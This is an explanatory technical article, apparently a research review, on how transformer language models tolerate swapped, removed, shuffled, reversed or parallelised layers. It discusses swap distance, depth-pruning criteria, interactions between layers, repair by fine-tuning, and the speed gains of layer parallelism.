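Garcia's swap distance is the average KL divergence between the original model and the model with two layers exchanged. The tests covered only neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, but layers up to three positions apart in Qwen3-8B and Pythia 1.4B.

| Model | Pairs tested | Pairs below 0.10 nats | Lowest distance | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 31 | 0.001 | 25 and 26 |
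| Qwen3-8B | 102 | 18 | 0.056 | 25 and 26 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 66 | 19 | 0.023 | 19 and 20 |

In all three models, swapping two neighbouring layers does the least damage about 70% of the way through Qwen3-8B and 80% of the way through the other two. This would make sense if the residual stream has grown by then, because normalization makes each layer's contribution affect the next layer less when the stream's norm is large.

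The models differ considerably in how much a swap changes their output. The swap that changed the output least had a distance of 0.056 nats in Qwen3-8B and 0.001 in Llama 3.1 8B. By one of Garcia's counts, 26 of the 31 Llama pairs were below 0.05, so most neighbouring swaps in that model changed the output less than any swap in Qwen3-8B. The comparison is only approximate because Garcia used fewer and shorter prompts for Llama.

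One of the Llama results is hard to reconcile with the depth profiles. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and therefore 31 neighbouring pairs, so the count of 31 swaps must include the swap of the first two layers. A distance below 0.10 nats would make that swap mild, but Lad and colleagues found that swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model they tested, including two from the closely related Llama 3.2 family. Until someone repeats the measurement, it is weak evidence that Llama 3.1 8B is an exception.

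The skip and swap figures can be compared roughly, because the rise in loss after an intervention would equal the KL divergence if the original model's probabilities exactly matched the true frequencies of the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, skipping layer 25 raised the loss by about 0.088 nats, while swapping layers 25 and 26 gave a KL divergence of 0.001. But in Qwen3-8B, skipping layer 17 raised the loss by only 0.025 nats, less than the 0.056 for the best swap. The mildest change to a model is therefore not necessarily a swap, though these figures come from different layers and texts and so do not show that a swap is worse than a skip at the same place.

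Swap distances still partly indicate which layers a model can do without. Garcia ranked pairs of layers by swap distance and by how much removing a layer harmed the model. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.48 in Pythia 1.4B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B. A moderate correlation is plausible because moving or removing a layer that adds little will usually do little harm. But a layer can also make a large contribution that hardly depends on its neighbour, and skipping such a layer would do much more harm than swapping it with that neighbour.

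### Changes during Pythia's training

Pythia's developers published copies of the models from different stages of training, so one can see when these differences arise. Garcia tested Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B at five points, from their random starting weights to the end of training at step 143,000. For each of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, Garcia subtracted the swap distance from the replacement distance. The larger this gap, the more damage replacing one layer with the other does compared with swapping them.

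The average gap grew, though not steadily, from 0.035 to 0.263 nats in Pythia 410M and from 0.034 to 0.403 in Pythia 1.4B. In a second test, which included pairs up to three positions apart, the average gap in Pythia 1.4B was about zero after 1,000 steps and 0.347 by the end. Over that period, the gap widened for 92% of the pairs in Pythia 1.4B and 82% in Pythia 410M.

A few pairs account for much of the average. At the end of training, the median gap between neighbours was 0.148 nats in Pythia 410M but only 0.067 in Pythia 1.4B, even though the larger model had the higher average. Pythia 1.4B's largest gap, at the edge of the stack, was 2.36 nats, and most of its pairs had a smaller gap than the average suggests.

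These figures track the difference between replacement damage and swap damage. The gap widened during training, so replacement damage rose by more than swap damage, which means that neighbouring layers became harder to substitute for each other faster than their order came to matter. The figures do not show whether swaps themselves became milder. Both kinds of damage may well have started low and risen, because a model with random weights has learned almost nothing that a rearrangement could destroy.

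## Removing several middle layers at once

Removing one middle layer usually does little harm, but the damage tends to grow faster than the number of layers removed. Researchers have studied layer removal closely because a model with fewer layers needs less memory and runs faster. They call it depth pruning.

### Removing a block from the centre

Sun and colleagues removed a block of layers centred on the middle of the stack and widened the block step by step. In the frozen 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the median of the rescaled benchmark scores fell gradually as the block grew. The performance of the 24-layer BERT-Large also declined gradually, but its standard evaluation includes some fine-tuning, which gave the model a chance to adapt.

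They repeated the test on Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, and Llama 2 70B, which has 80. When they plotted the scores against the fraction of layers removed, all three models followed similar curves, even though a quarter of the layers is 8, 10 or 20 depending on the model. Within this family, the fraction of layers removed therefore predicts the damage better than the number removed.

Removing the same fraction of layers can affect model families very differently. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed larger and larger blocks of layers from seven models and tested them on MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge in many subjects. Accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing about 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2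 and 20% in the first Qwen models.

Newer models also show no simple relation between size and tolerance for layer removal. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, removed about a quarter of the layers from five models. They searched for the layers whose removal would do the least harm and fitted a linear map to replace them.

| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise |
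|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7 of 28 | 26.5 | 37.7 | 42% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 of 34 | 32.0 | 35.9 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 13.7 | 22.6 | 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10 of 40 | 15.0 | 21.9 | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16 of 64 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 32% |

### Contiguous blocks and averaged weights

Calvo González and colleagues measured how removing each possible contiguous block of layers from Llama 2 7B affected its perplexity. The model has 32 layers, which gives 528 such blocks. Its perplexity was 6.2 with all layers in place, and only short blocks could be removed without raising it significantly.

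The damage also accelerates when the removed layers are scattered. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports results for Llama 2 7B under SLEB, a 2024 method that removes one layer at a time, each time picking the layer whose removal raises perplexity least. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.2 with 3 layers removed, 19.5 with 6, 27.5 with 9 and 58.1 with 12. Going from 3 to 6 layers removed raised the loss by 0.31 nats, while going from 9 to 12 raised it by 0.75. Another selection method, Shortened LLaMA, gave a perplexity of 16.7 with 3 layers removed but 304.5 with 12, so the choice of layers matters more as more are removed.

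Calvo González and colleagues also merged the layers of each of the same contiguous blocks into a single layer with averaged weights, and the results were nearly identical to deleting the block. They suggest that averaging fails because the layers' weights started from different random values. The hundredth unit in one layer's MLP has no particular connection to the hundredth unit in the next, so averaging mixes unrelated numbers. If ten weight matrices are unrelated and similar in size, their average is only about a third as large as each of them. An MLP applies at least two such matrices in succession, which would shrink its output to about a tenth, so the merged layer would add little more than a deleted one.

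Later tests also count against averaging. Garcia found that averaging two layers can produce a KL divergence orders of magnitude larger than swapping them. Su and colleagues tested LaCo, a 2024 method that merges similar layers, and got better results at every budget by deleting the layers that LaCo would have merged.

### Criteria for choosing layers

The best-known early criteria rest on the idea that a layer matters little if its output closely resembles its input. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, defined a layer's Block Influence as

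BI(l) = 1 − average cosine similarity of x(l) and x(l+1)

where the average runs over many tokens. A layer that hardly turns the residual stream scores close to zero. Men and colleagues scored every layer once and deleted those with the lowest scores. Llama 2 13B lost 10 of its 40 layers this way, and its MMLU accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 52.2%.

Gromov and colleagues scored whole blocks instead. For a block of n layers starting at layer l, they computed the angular distance

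d = arccos( cosine similarity of x(l) and x(l+n) ) / π

on the last token of each text, because only that token has access to the entire text. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. They then removed the block with the smallest distance, reasoning that the next layer would receive an input close to its usual one. The most similar blocks generally lay deep in the stack, just short of the final layer.

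Both scores measure how much the stream changes, not how much later layers rely on the change. Garcia instead looked for pairs of layers with a low swap distance and deleted one layer from each pair. Swap distance reflects the effect of a swap on the model's predictions. The table shows how much this method and others raise perplexity on Wikipedia text in two newer models, without retraining. CKA (centered kernel alignment) measures how similarly two layers represent a set of inputs.

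| Basis for the choice | Qwen3-8B, 1 layer | Qwen3-8B, 3 layers | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 layer | Llama 3.1 8B, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap distance | 2.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
| SLEB | 2.5% | 11.2% | 9.2% | 28.3% |
| Block Influence | 2.5% | 20.3% | 24.1% | 489.5% |
| CKA | 9.6% | 24.3% | – | – |
| Random | 6.6% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |

On Qwen3-8B, swap distance did about as well as SLEB, and CKA did worse than random choice. The 10.2% figure comes from a version that removed all three layers from a cluster between layers 15 and 21, numbered from 0. Spreading the removals out raised perplexity by 15.3%. On Llama 3.1 8B, swap distance did no better than random choice when removing three layers, and SLEB did clearly better than both. Replacement distance did much worse than swap distance on Qwen3-8B and about as well on Llama.

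Each random result comes from a single set of layers, so it is an unreliable baseline. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026), three random selections in a Mistral model produced perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7.

The 489.5% rise with Block Influence on Llama 3.1 8B is also weak evidence against the criterion itself. Garcia used the scores to remove layers 2, 3 and 5, which are close to the sensitive start of the stack. Su and colleagues computed Block Influence for the instruction-tuned version of the same model and removed deep layers. Details of the calculation may explain why the two chose different layers.

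### Different tests favour different layers

Su and colleagues removed 8 of the 32 layers from Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, using the same kind of linear repair each time. When they chose layers to keep perplexity low, they removed middle layers, which gave a perplexity of 22.6 but cut MMLU accuracy from 68.4% to 27.0%, barely above guessing. When they used Block Influence to choose, they removed deep layers, which gave a worse perplexity of 39.4 but kept MMLU accuracy at 67.1%. The middle layers that matter least for predicting Wikipedia text can therefore be essential for answering exam questions.

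Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, found a similar mismatch in Qwen3 8B. They ranked the layers by their effect on perplexity and, separately, by their effect on common-sense questions, then removed nine layers under each ranking. Average perplexity was 32 with the first ranking and about 54,000 with the second, yet average accuracy on six benchmarks was almost the same, at 54.7% and 53.3%. Kim and colleagues conclude that a layer is redundant only relative to a given test and text. Their two rankings used different tests and different texts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the test from that of the text.

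They also compared seven ways of searching for a good set of layers and concluded that elaborate searches improve little on scoring each layer once. Many of their results support this, but they compared the methods only with each other, not with the best possible set. Su and colleagues found the best set in smaller searches. With eight layers removed and no repair, scoring each layer once gave a perplexity 33% above the best possible in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B.

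### Why single-layer scores do not add up

In Garcia's results for GPT-2 Medium, skipping three layers together raised perplexity more than their separate effects would predict. Skipping layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised it by between 5% and 7%. If these increases simply compounded, skipping all three would raise it by 18.0%, but the actual rise was 22.3%.

The linear approximation for two successive layers does not predict this excess. Skipping both layers loses f + g + J_g f, which is slightly less than the sum of the two separate skip errors, because that sum counts the interaction J_g f twice. The extra damage must therefore come from effects that the approximation leaves out, or from how the rest of the model turns an error in the stream into worse predictions.

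Su and colleagues measured these interactions directly. They divided four models into groups of two layers, removed every possible combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model), and recorded the loss for each of about 53,000 shortened models. In each model, three to five groups, usually the first ones, were critical, meaning that removing one of them alone more than doubled perplexity. Removing two critical groups together increased the loss by less than the sum of their separate increases, because removing either one was enough to make the model fail.

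The other groups showed the opposite pattern. Removing two nearby groups did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The excess shrank as the groups got farther apart and was close to zero beyond about 10 layers. Adding up the separate damages also gave larger errors as more groups were removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error averaged 7% of the total damage for two groups and 25% for six.

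The effect of removing several layers differs from the sum of their individual effects. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fact that removing one layer changes the input to every later layer. Su and colleagues tested a version of this idea by adding each missing group's average contribution back into the residual stream. The interaction between neighbouring groups remained, so a shift in the average input cannot explain it, though shifts that vary between texts still could.

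The curvature of the loss is another possible explanation for the extra damage. Because KL divergence grows with the square of a small error, two equal errors in the same direction do twice as much damage together as the sum of what each does alone. But Su and colleagues found that curvature would also add damage when the removed groups of layers are far apart, and such groups hardly interact.

The only explanation with some support is that nearby layers do similar things, so one can partly compensate for the loss of another unless both are removed. Among groups the same distance apart, those with more similar contributions interacted more strongly in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The link was weak in Qwen3-14B and absent in Gemma-3-4B, so the cause remains uncertain.

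These interactions make a contiguous block a poor choice when removing many layers. With eight or more layers removed and no repair, the best selection always consisted of two or three separate runs. Removing the best single block instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. The experiments of Sun and colleagues and of Calvo González and colleagues, which removed contiguous blocks, therefore understate how many layers a model can lose. Even with the best selection, however, removing 8 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers without repair raised perplexity from 13.7 to at least 33.6.

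### Repair and fine-tuning

Adding a linear repair after removal reverses the advice about contiguous blocks. Su and colleagues used ReplaceMe, which adjusts the layer just before a gap so that its MLP output also includes an estimate of what the missing layers would have added. One linear map replaces all the layers in a gap, so it can account for the interactions between them. With this repair, the best layers to remove formed a single block, or a block and one short run. When 12 layers were removed from Llama 3.1 8B, the best selection without repair had a perplexity of 84.2. Repairing that selection lowered the perplexity to 44.1, and choosing the layers with the repair in mind lowered it to 35.1.

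Sun and colleagues removed middle layers from Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned all the remaining weights for one pass through the training questions of ARC Challenge, a science test. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the test when they had removed less than about 30% of the layers, but lowered it when they had removed more. They tried only one task and one training recipe, so 30% is not a general limit.

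Gromov and colleagues got better results with broader training. They fine-tuned their shortened models on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text, adjusting only a small set of added weights. After fine-tuning, the loss on new text was near its original level and rose slowly as they removed more layers, even past the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Fine-tuning also made the choice of layers less important. Removing the deepest layers, except the last, worked badly before fine-tuning but nearly matched the angular-distance method afterward. Gromov and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning mainly repairs the mismatch at the gap and does not teach the model new knowledge.

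Even much longer training may not restore all of a model's abilities. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) describes removing between 4 and 26 layers from Nemotron-H 8B, a model that combines attention with Mamba, another kind of sequence layer. After further training on 126 billion tokens to imitate a full model, the shortened versions were still significantly worse at mathematics and coding, though their scores on knowledge tests had barely changed.

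## Running the middle layers in shuffled or reversed order

Shuffling or reversing a group of layers keeps every layer but changes the input to nearly all of them, so it disturbs the model far more than a single swap. Even so, language models lose their abilities gradually as the reordered group grows, and they perform better with the middle layers in the wrong order than with those layers removed.

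### Reversing and shuffling Llama 2 and BERT

Sun and colleagues took the same progressively larger blocks of middle layers that they removed in their skipping tests and changed the order of the layers within each block, leaving the layers on either side in place. They reversed the order in one experiment and shuffled it in another, averaging the scores for shuffling over ten random seeds.

In both Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, shuffling did the least damage, reversing did more, and skipping the same layers did the most. Sun and colleagues conclude that layers can still contribute when their input comes from a layer that doesn't normally precede them. The Llama results are cleaner evidence, because BERT's evaluation includes fine-tuning. Mistral 7B followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2 7B, but reordering hurt Pythia 6.9B more.

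### Counting inverted pairs

Sun and colleagues suggest that shuffling does less damage than reversal because reversal is the exact opposite of the trained order, so any random order must be at least as consistent with training. Counting inverted pairs, meaning pairs of layers that run in the opposite of their trained order, makes this more precise. A group of M layers contains M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and reversal inverts all of them. A random order has an even chance of inverting each pair, so it inverts half of them on average. The table gives the counts for a group of 11 layers, along with Kendall's tau, the measure of disorder that Veit and colleagues used for image networks.

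| Change to a group of 11 layers | Inverted pairs (of 55) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbours | 1 | 0.96 |
| Swap the first and last of the group | 19 | 0.31 |
| Shuffle (average) | 27.5 | 0 |
| Reverse | 55 | −1 |

The linear approximation for two layers shows why this count should matter. For a group of layers with small contributions, the output is about

x + Σ f_i + Σ J_j f_i

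where the second sum covers every pair in which layer i runs before layer j. Reordering leaves the first sum unchanged. For each inverted pair, it replaces J_j f_i with J_i f_j, so the total error is the sum of

J_i f_j − J_j f_i

over all inverted pairs. Since each pair is in the wrong order in half of all shuffles, the average error vector over all shuffles is half the error of the reversal.

The KL divergence of the predictions grows roughly with the square of the combined error when that error is small. The average shuffle should therefore cause half the KL divergence of a reversal if the pair errors point in unrelated directions, and about a quarter if they all point the same way.

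The formula also explains how reversing layers can do less damage than skipping them, even though the number of pairs grows faster than the number of layers. In the earlier two-number example, a swap moved the output by 0.014 and a skip moved it by about 0.1. If errors of those sizes all pointed the same way, reversing would do less damage than skipping for groups of up to about 15 layers. If the errors pointed in unrelated directions, the limit would be about 100 layers.

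This approximation includes only pairwise errors. It leaves out interactions among three or more layers, and a group of 11 layers contains 165 possible trios. A shuffle can also do more damage than a reversal, because pair errors can cancel. If two errors are equal and opposite, they cancel in a reversal, which includes both, but a shuffle that inverts only one of the pairs leaves its error in place.

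Results from BERT show another limit of counting inverted pairs. Swapping two layers that are d positions apart inverts 2d − 1 pairs, because each also changes order with every layer between them. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell further as the distance grew, which fits this count, but the trend reversed at distances above nine. Swapping layers 1 and 12 inverts 21 of BERT's 66 pairs, more than any other single swap, yet the model scored 70%, compared with 80% in its normal order. Swapping layers 1 and 11 inverts fewer pairs but gave only 62%. Zhao and colleagues infer that BERT's first and last layers are remarkably similar, so the effect of a swap depends on which layers move as well as how many pairs it inverts.

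The count also can't explain Pythia 6.9B's lower tolerance, since Pythia has as many layers as Llama 2 7B. Either the pair errors are larger in Pythia, or its later layers amplify them more.

### How much a perplexity of 9.1 costs

Calvo González and colleagues shuffled every possible contiguous block of layers in Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity on general text. They drew a new random order each time the model processed an input, so their figures average over many orders. Shuffling the early layers or the last two raised perplexity significantly, but shuffling long stretches in between raised it much less. In their main example, shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1.

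They describe this as "little impact". Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, the extra loss per token is

ln(9.1 / 6.2) ≈ 0.38 nats

The shuffled model therefore typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than the original does. This is a large drop compared with the effect of single-layer changes. For example, skipping layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B raised the loss by only about 0.088 nats in Garcia's test, though that test used different text.

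"Little impact" is a fairer description if one expected the model to break down. With a third of its layers shuffled, the model has a perplexity of 9.1, while a model that spread its probability evenly over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. The shuffled model clearly still uses most of what it learned about language, but it is noticeably worse, and "little impact" would be a poor description for anyone planning to use it.

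The average may also hide larger increases in loss on some tokens. If the loss rose by 3.8 nats on one token in ten and stayed the same on the rest, the average increase would still be 0.38 nats. Such a model could write fluent text but often fail where one exact token matters, as in a calculation.

Calvo González and colleagues take the mild effect of shuffling as a sign that many middle layers work at the same level of abstraction, contrary to the view that each layer builds more complex features from those of the layers before it. The results are also consistent with layers that do build on one another but depend only slightly on any other single layer. Many such small dependencies could add up to the observed loss. If the 0.38 nats were spread evenly over the 27.5 pairs that an average shuffle of 11 layers inverts, each pair would account for only 0.014 nats.

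### Tasks that suffer most

Sun and colleagues found that scores fell fastest on the GSM8K word problems and the ARC science questions, and more slowly on HellaSwag's continuations and WinoGrande's ambiguous pronouns. They conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order. They think a plausible continuation requires only understanding meaning, while reasoning also has a structure that the layers must process in order.

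However, the same tasks also declined fastest when layers were skipped, which leaves the remaining layers in their trained order. These tasks may be sensitive to any disturbance of the middle layers. To show that they depend on order in particular, the extra harm from shuffling, compared with skipping, would have to be larger for them than for the other tasks.

Answer length may also explain the decline on GSM8K, where a model writes out several steps, but it cannot explain the decline on ARC, where the model only chooses among given options. An example from Sun and colleagues also suggests that the arithmetic itself suffers. They ran a few central layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel and asked for the total cost of three sets of clothes. The altered model was right to multiply each price by three, but it calculated 3 × 42 as 142 instead of 126.

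To test arithmetic without long answers, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and checked only the first token of its answers to 200 short problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing layers near the middle still caused large drops in accuracy. In a separate test on three models, removing certain layers badly damaged mathematics and programming but left written summaries mostly intact. Summaries are also long, so length alone cannot be the cause, although a summary, unlike a sum, can be worded in many acceptable ways.

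Results also depend on the scoring method. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, only removing the earliest layers lowered scores much. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. GSM8K requires generated answers, so part of its steep decline is probably due to the scoring method.

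Scoring does not explain the whole difference between tasks. Song and colleagues used probability-based scoring throughout and found that removing middle layers from Llama 3.1 8B hardly affected HellaSwag but lowered accuracy on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. The drops on MathQA were small, however.

Difficulty may explain some of the remaining gap. Calvo González and colleagues ran pairs of neighbouring layers in parallel across layers 10 to 28 of Llama 2 7B, then tested the model on multiple-choice questions. The table rescales their results so that 0% matches guessing and 100% matches the unaltered model.

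| Benchmark | Accuracy above guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 91% |
| WinoGrande | 80% |
| ARC Challenge | 74% |
| MMLU | 49% |

The drops in score fit question difficulty better than a simple divide between reasoning and meaning. Both ARC sets contain science questions, but scores fell much more on the harder one. MMLU scores fell the most, even though many of its questions test knowledge more than step-by-step reasoning. WinoGrande, one of the "semantic" tasks, had a larger drop than ARC Easy. On a hard question, the model may rate the right option only slightly above the others, so a small error can change its answer. However, the experiment ran pairs of layers in parallel and did not shuffle them.

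The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Sun and colleagues draw, namely that disturbing the middle layers can damage arithmetic directly, even when the answer is a single token. It is still unclear whether arithmetic depends especially on the order of those layers. Running Shrestha and colleagues' one-token test on a shuffled model and on one with skipped layers, with the two matched for overall rise in loss, could help settle this.

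### A transformer for tables

Reordering also did considerable damage to TabPFN-3, a transformer that works with tables instead of text. It receives rows with known labels and uses them to classify new rows without retraining. A few smaller blocks first turn each row into a vector, and 24 layers then compare the rows. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the order of these 24 layers in the frozen model and tested the reordered model on 60 datasets.

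| Order of the 24 layers | Average accuracy | Datasets on which the trained order did better |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.806 | – |
| Shuffled | 0.650 | 58 of 60 |
| Reversed | 0.682 | 56 of 60 |

These drops are not directly comparable with those in language models because Gong and colleagues reversed all 24 layers, while Sun and colleagues kept the outer layers in place. The averages also combine datasets with different numbers of classes, so guessing would score much better on some than on others. An average accuracy of 0.650 could mean that the model still performs well on many datasets or that it does little better than guessing on several.

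The new orders also changed how the row vectors develop through the stack. Gong and colleagues counted how many independent directions they needed to capture 90% of the variation among the vectors. In the trained order, this number rose to a peak of 1.94 times its final value, then shrank near the output. The ratio of peak to final value fell to 1.05 after shuffling and 1.01 after reversal, so the late contraction almost disappeared. The contraction was weaker on all 60 datasets. However, reversal weakened it slightly more than shuffling did but left the model more accurate than shuffling did, so the loss of contraction does not by itself determine the loss of accuracy.

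The accuracy figures contradict the simple pair count, which predicts that reversal should do more damage. One possible reason is that Gong and colleagues describe a single shuffled order, which may have been unusually bad by chance. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 random orders of BERT for each number of layers they kept in place, and many orders did well above chance even when the typical one did no better than guessing. Pair errors might also partly cancel in the reversed TabPFN-3. With 24 layers and 276 pairs, the total error may also be too large for the approximation to hold.

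### Learning to work in another order

BERT can adapt quickly to a new layer order if training continues. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their shuffled models for fewer than 2,000 weight updates, compared with more than a million in BERT's original training. Some of the shuffled models with at least five of the 12 layers still in place matched or exceeded the original accuracy. The layers evidently needed only modest changes to work in new positions, at least for the one task that Zhao and colleagues tested.

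Other researchers vary the order during training. *LayerShuffle* (2024) presents vision transformers that run their layers in a new random order for every training batch. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built a language model that selects layers from a shared library and chooses their order as it runs. It performed competitively with several standard designs, and its typical layer orders differed by language and script. This suggests that one order may not suit every input when a model learns to choose among them, but it does not show that a model trained in one fixed order would benefit from another.

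## Running middle layers in parallel

Shuffled layers still run one after another, so changing their order saves no time. If the middle layers depend only slightly on one another, several of them could take the same input and run at once. No layer in the group could use the others' outputs, but the group would take about as long as a single layer if the hardware can run them all in parallel.

### From a sequential pair to a parallel pair

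Calvo González and colleagues start from two successive layers, k and k+1. Let A stand for a layer's attention and F for its MLP, each including its normalization step. In sequence, the two layers compute

a_k = A_k(x)
m_k = F_k(x + a_k)
a_{k+1} = A_{k+1}(x + a_k + m_k)
m_{k+1} = F_{k+1}(x + a_k + m_k + a_{k+1})
y = x + a_k + m_k + a_{k+1} + m_{k+1}

The second layer depends on the first only through a_k + m_k, the first layer's contribution, which is part of the input to both A_{k+1} and F_{k+1}. Deleting it from those two inputs gives the parallel pair, in which a prime marks the second layer's altered outputs:

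a′_{k+1} = A_{k+1}(x)
m′_{k+1} = F_{k+1}(x + a′_{k+1})
ŷ = x + a_k + m_k + a′_{k+1} + m′_{k+1}

The first layer computes the same output as before. The second layer's attention now reads x, and its MLP reads x plus the output of its own attention. Both layers' outputs are still added to the residual stream in full, so the only error is the change in the second layer's output, which is J_g f in the two-layer approximation.

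### Summing and averaging

Summing the contributions of M layers gives x + Σ f_i(x). Sun and colleagues instead describe averaging the layers' outputs, which gives x + (1/M) Σ f_i(x). With 11 layers, each contribution has 9% of its normal strength. The experiment therefore both prevents the layers from using one another's outputs and weakens every layer's contribution.

In Llama 2 7B, this averaged version ranked between skipping and reversing. As the group of parallel layers grew, scores fell gradually on every benchmark except the GSM8K word problems, where the model failed at a much smaller group size. Because of the averaging, these results overstate how much running layers in parallel lowers scores.

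*FFN Fusion* (Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues, 2025) compared reversing with summing in a 49-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3.1 70B, in which some stretches of layers have an MLP but no attention. On four such stretches of five to eight layers, the accuracy of the two methods differed by at most 0.22 points on a 100-point scale, and summing did better on three. This suggests that averaging did worse than reversing in Llama 2 mainly because it weakened each layer's contribution, although layers without attention may behave differently from whole layers.

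### Feeding the average back through the group

Sun and colleagues also fed the averaged output back into the same parallel group. Three passes did significantly better than one, and looping was the best of their variants for both Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, slightly ahead of shuffling. In Llama 2 7B, the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the group, except for groups of 29 and 31 layers, which cover nearly the whole model.

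They tried looping because some layers might contribute only when the residual stream already contains the right information. On a second pass, each layer can respond to what the others added on the first. But looping also restores the magnitude lost by averaging the layers' outputs. If the contributions of M parallel layers stayed the same from pass to pass, each pass would add 1/M of their sum, so M passes would add all of it. This effect alone would make the best number of passes proportional to the number of layers.

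The earlier two-number example separates the two effects. The trained order gives (1.1, 1.11), and looping the averaged pair gives these results:

| Passes | Output | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.05, 1.05) | 0.078 |
| 2 | (1.1025, 1.1025) | 0.008 |
| 3 | (1.158, 1.158) | 0.075 |

Summing the two contributions in a single pass gives a distance of 0.010. Nearly all of the improvement from one pass to two therefore comes from restoring the magnitude, and the small remainder comes from letting the layers respond to each other. The third pass adds too much. Sun and colleagues saw the same kind of harm when the group held only one layer. Averaging does not shrink a single layer's contribution, and three passes did worse than one.

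But magnitude cannot easily explain why three passes did so well with large groups. For 11 layers, three passes would restore only about 27% of the summed contributions, while shuffling keeps all of them. Either the contributions grow on later passes, or using one another's outputs helps the layers more than the small example suggests. One could test this by comparing three averaged passes with a single pass whose averaged contribution is multiplied by three. Both would add the same amount if the layers' contributions did not depend on one another's outputs.

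### Pairs and longer groups

Calvo González and colleagues summed the layers' contributions in Llama 2 7B. They tried this with one long group of layers and with a series of pairs, where each pair receives the combined output of the previous pair. Depth here means the number of steps that must run in sequence.

| Arrangement | Depth | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32 | 6.2 | – |
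| Layers 17 to 27 in one group | 23 | 9.3 | 0.41 |
| Pairs from layer 4 to layer 29 | 19 | 9.1 | 0.38 |

Running layers in parallel pairs saved 13 steps and reduced performance slightly less than running one long group in parallel, which saved nine. Calvo González and colleagues had expected this because they assumed that local order matters less than global order.

A more specific reason is that longer groups lose more interactions between layers for each step they save. In a parallel group of M layers, no layer receives another's contribution, so the group loses M(M − 1)/2 pairwise interactions and saves M − 1 steps. That is M/2 interactions per step saved, or 1 for a pair, 1.5 for a triplet and 5 for a group of ten. (The depth of 23 implies that the long group had ten layers.) Consistent with this, Calvo González and colleagues found that triplets performed worse than pairs.

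The layers in a pair also receive inputs closer to those they received in training. The second layer in a pair lacks the contribution of only one layer that normally runs before it, while the last layer in a group of ten lacks the contributions of nine.

But some interactions matter more than others, and a simple count doesn't reflect this. Running the pairs in parallel removed 13 interactions and running the long group in parallel removed 45, yet the loss rose by nearly the same amount. One likely reason is that the pairs start at layer 4, and early layers are more sensitive to changes in their input. Neighbouring layers may also interact more strongly than distant ones.

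### Why the speed gain needs several GPUs

Large models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. According to Calvo González and colleagues, one layer of a large model can use a GPU's full capacity, even when processing a single text. Running a second layer in parallel then saves no time, because the two layers have to share the GPU.

Models that run on several GPUs usually use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weight matrices among the GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the result, and the GPUs then exchange and add their parts. They do this once after attention and once after the MLP, so a model with L layers needs 2L exchanges (*Parallel Track Transformers*, 2026). Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and needs 64 exchanges. Running 14 of those layers as seven parallel pairs reduces the depth to 25 and the number of exchanges to 50.

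Bercovich and colleagues point to a second benefit. GPUs work most efficiently on large operations, and tensor parallelism cuts each layer into smaller ones. Combining layers makes the operations larger again.

Calvo González and colleagues call their version Layer Parallelism. It puts one layer of each pair on each of two GPUs, so that a single exchange both collects the results and adds the two layers together. This saves time, but it changes the calculation. After attention, the exchange produces

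h = x + A_k(x) + A_{k+1}(x)

and both MLPs read this shared result, so the output is

h + F_k(h) + F_{k+1}(h)

In the exact parallel equation, each MLP receives only its own layer's attention output. Here the second MLP also receives the first layer's attention output, as it did in the trained model. But the first MLP now receives the second layer's attention output too, which it never received in training.

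The shared input also affects normalization, because each layer has its own learned scale for the normalized stream. Calvo González and colleagues kept the two layers' scales separate before attention but averaged them before the MLPs, which gave better perplexity than keeping them separate there too. They were surprised that the altered calculation worked so well in models that had never been trained with it.

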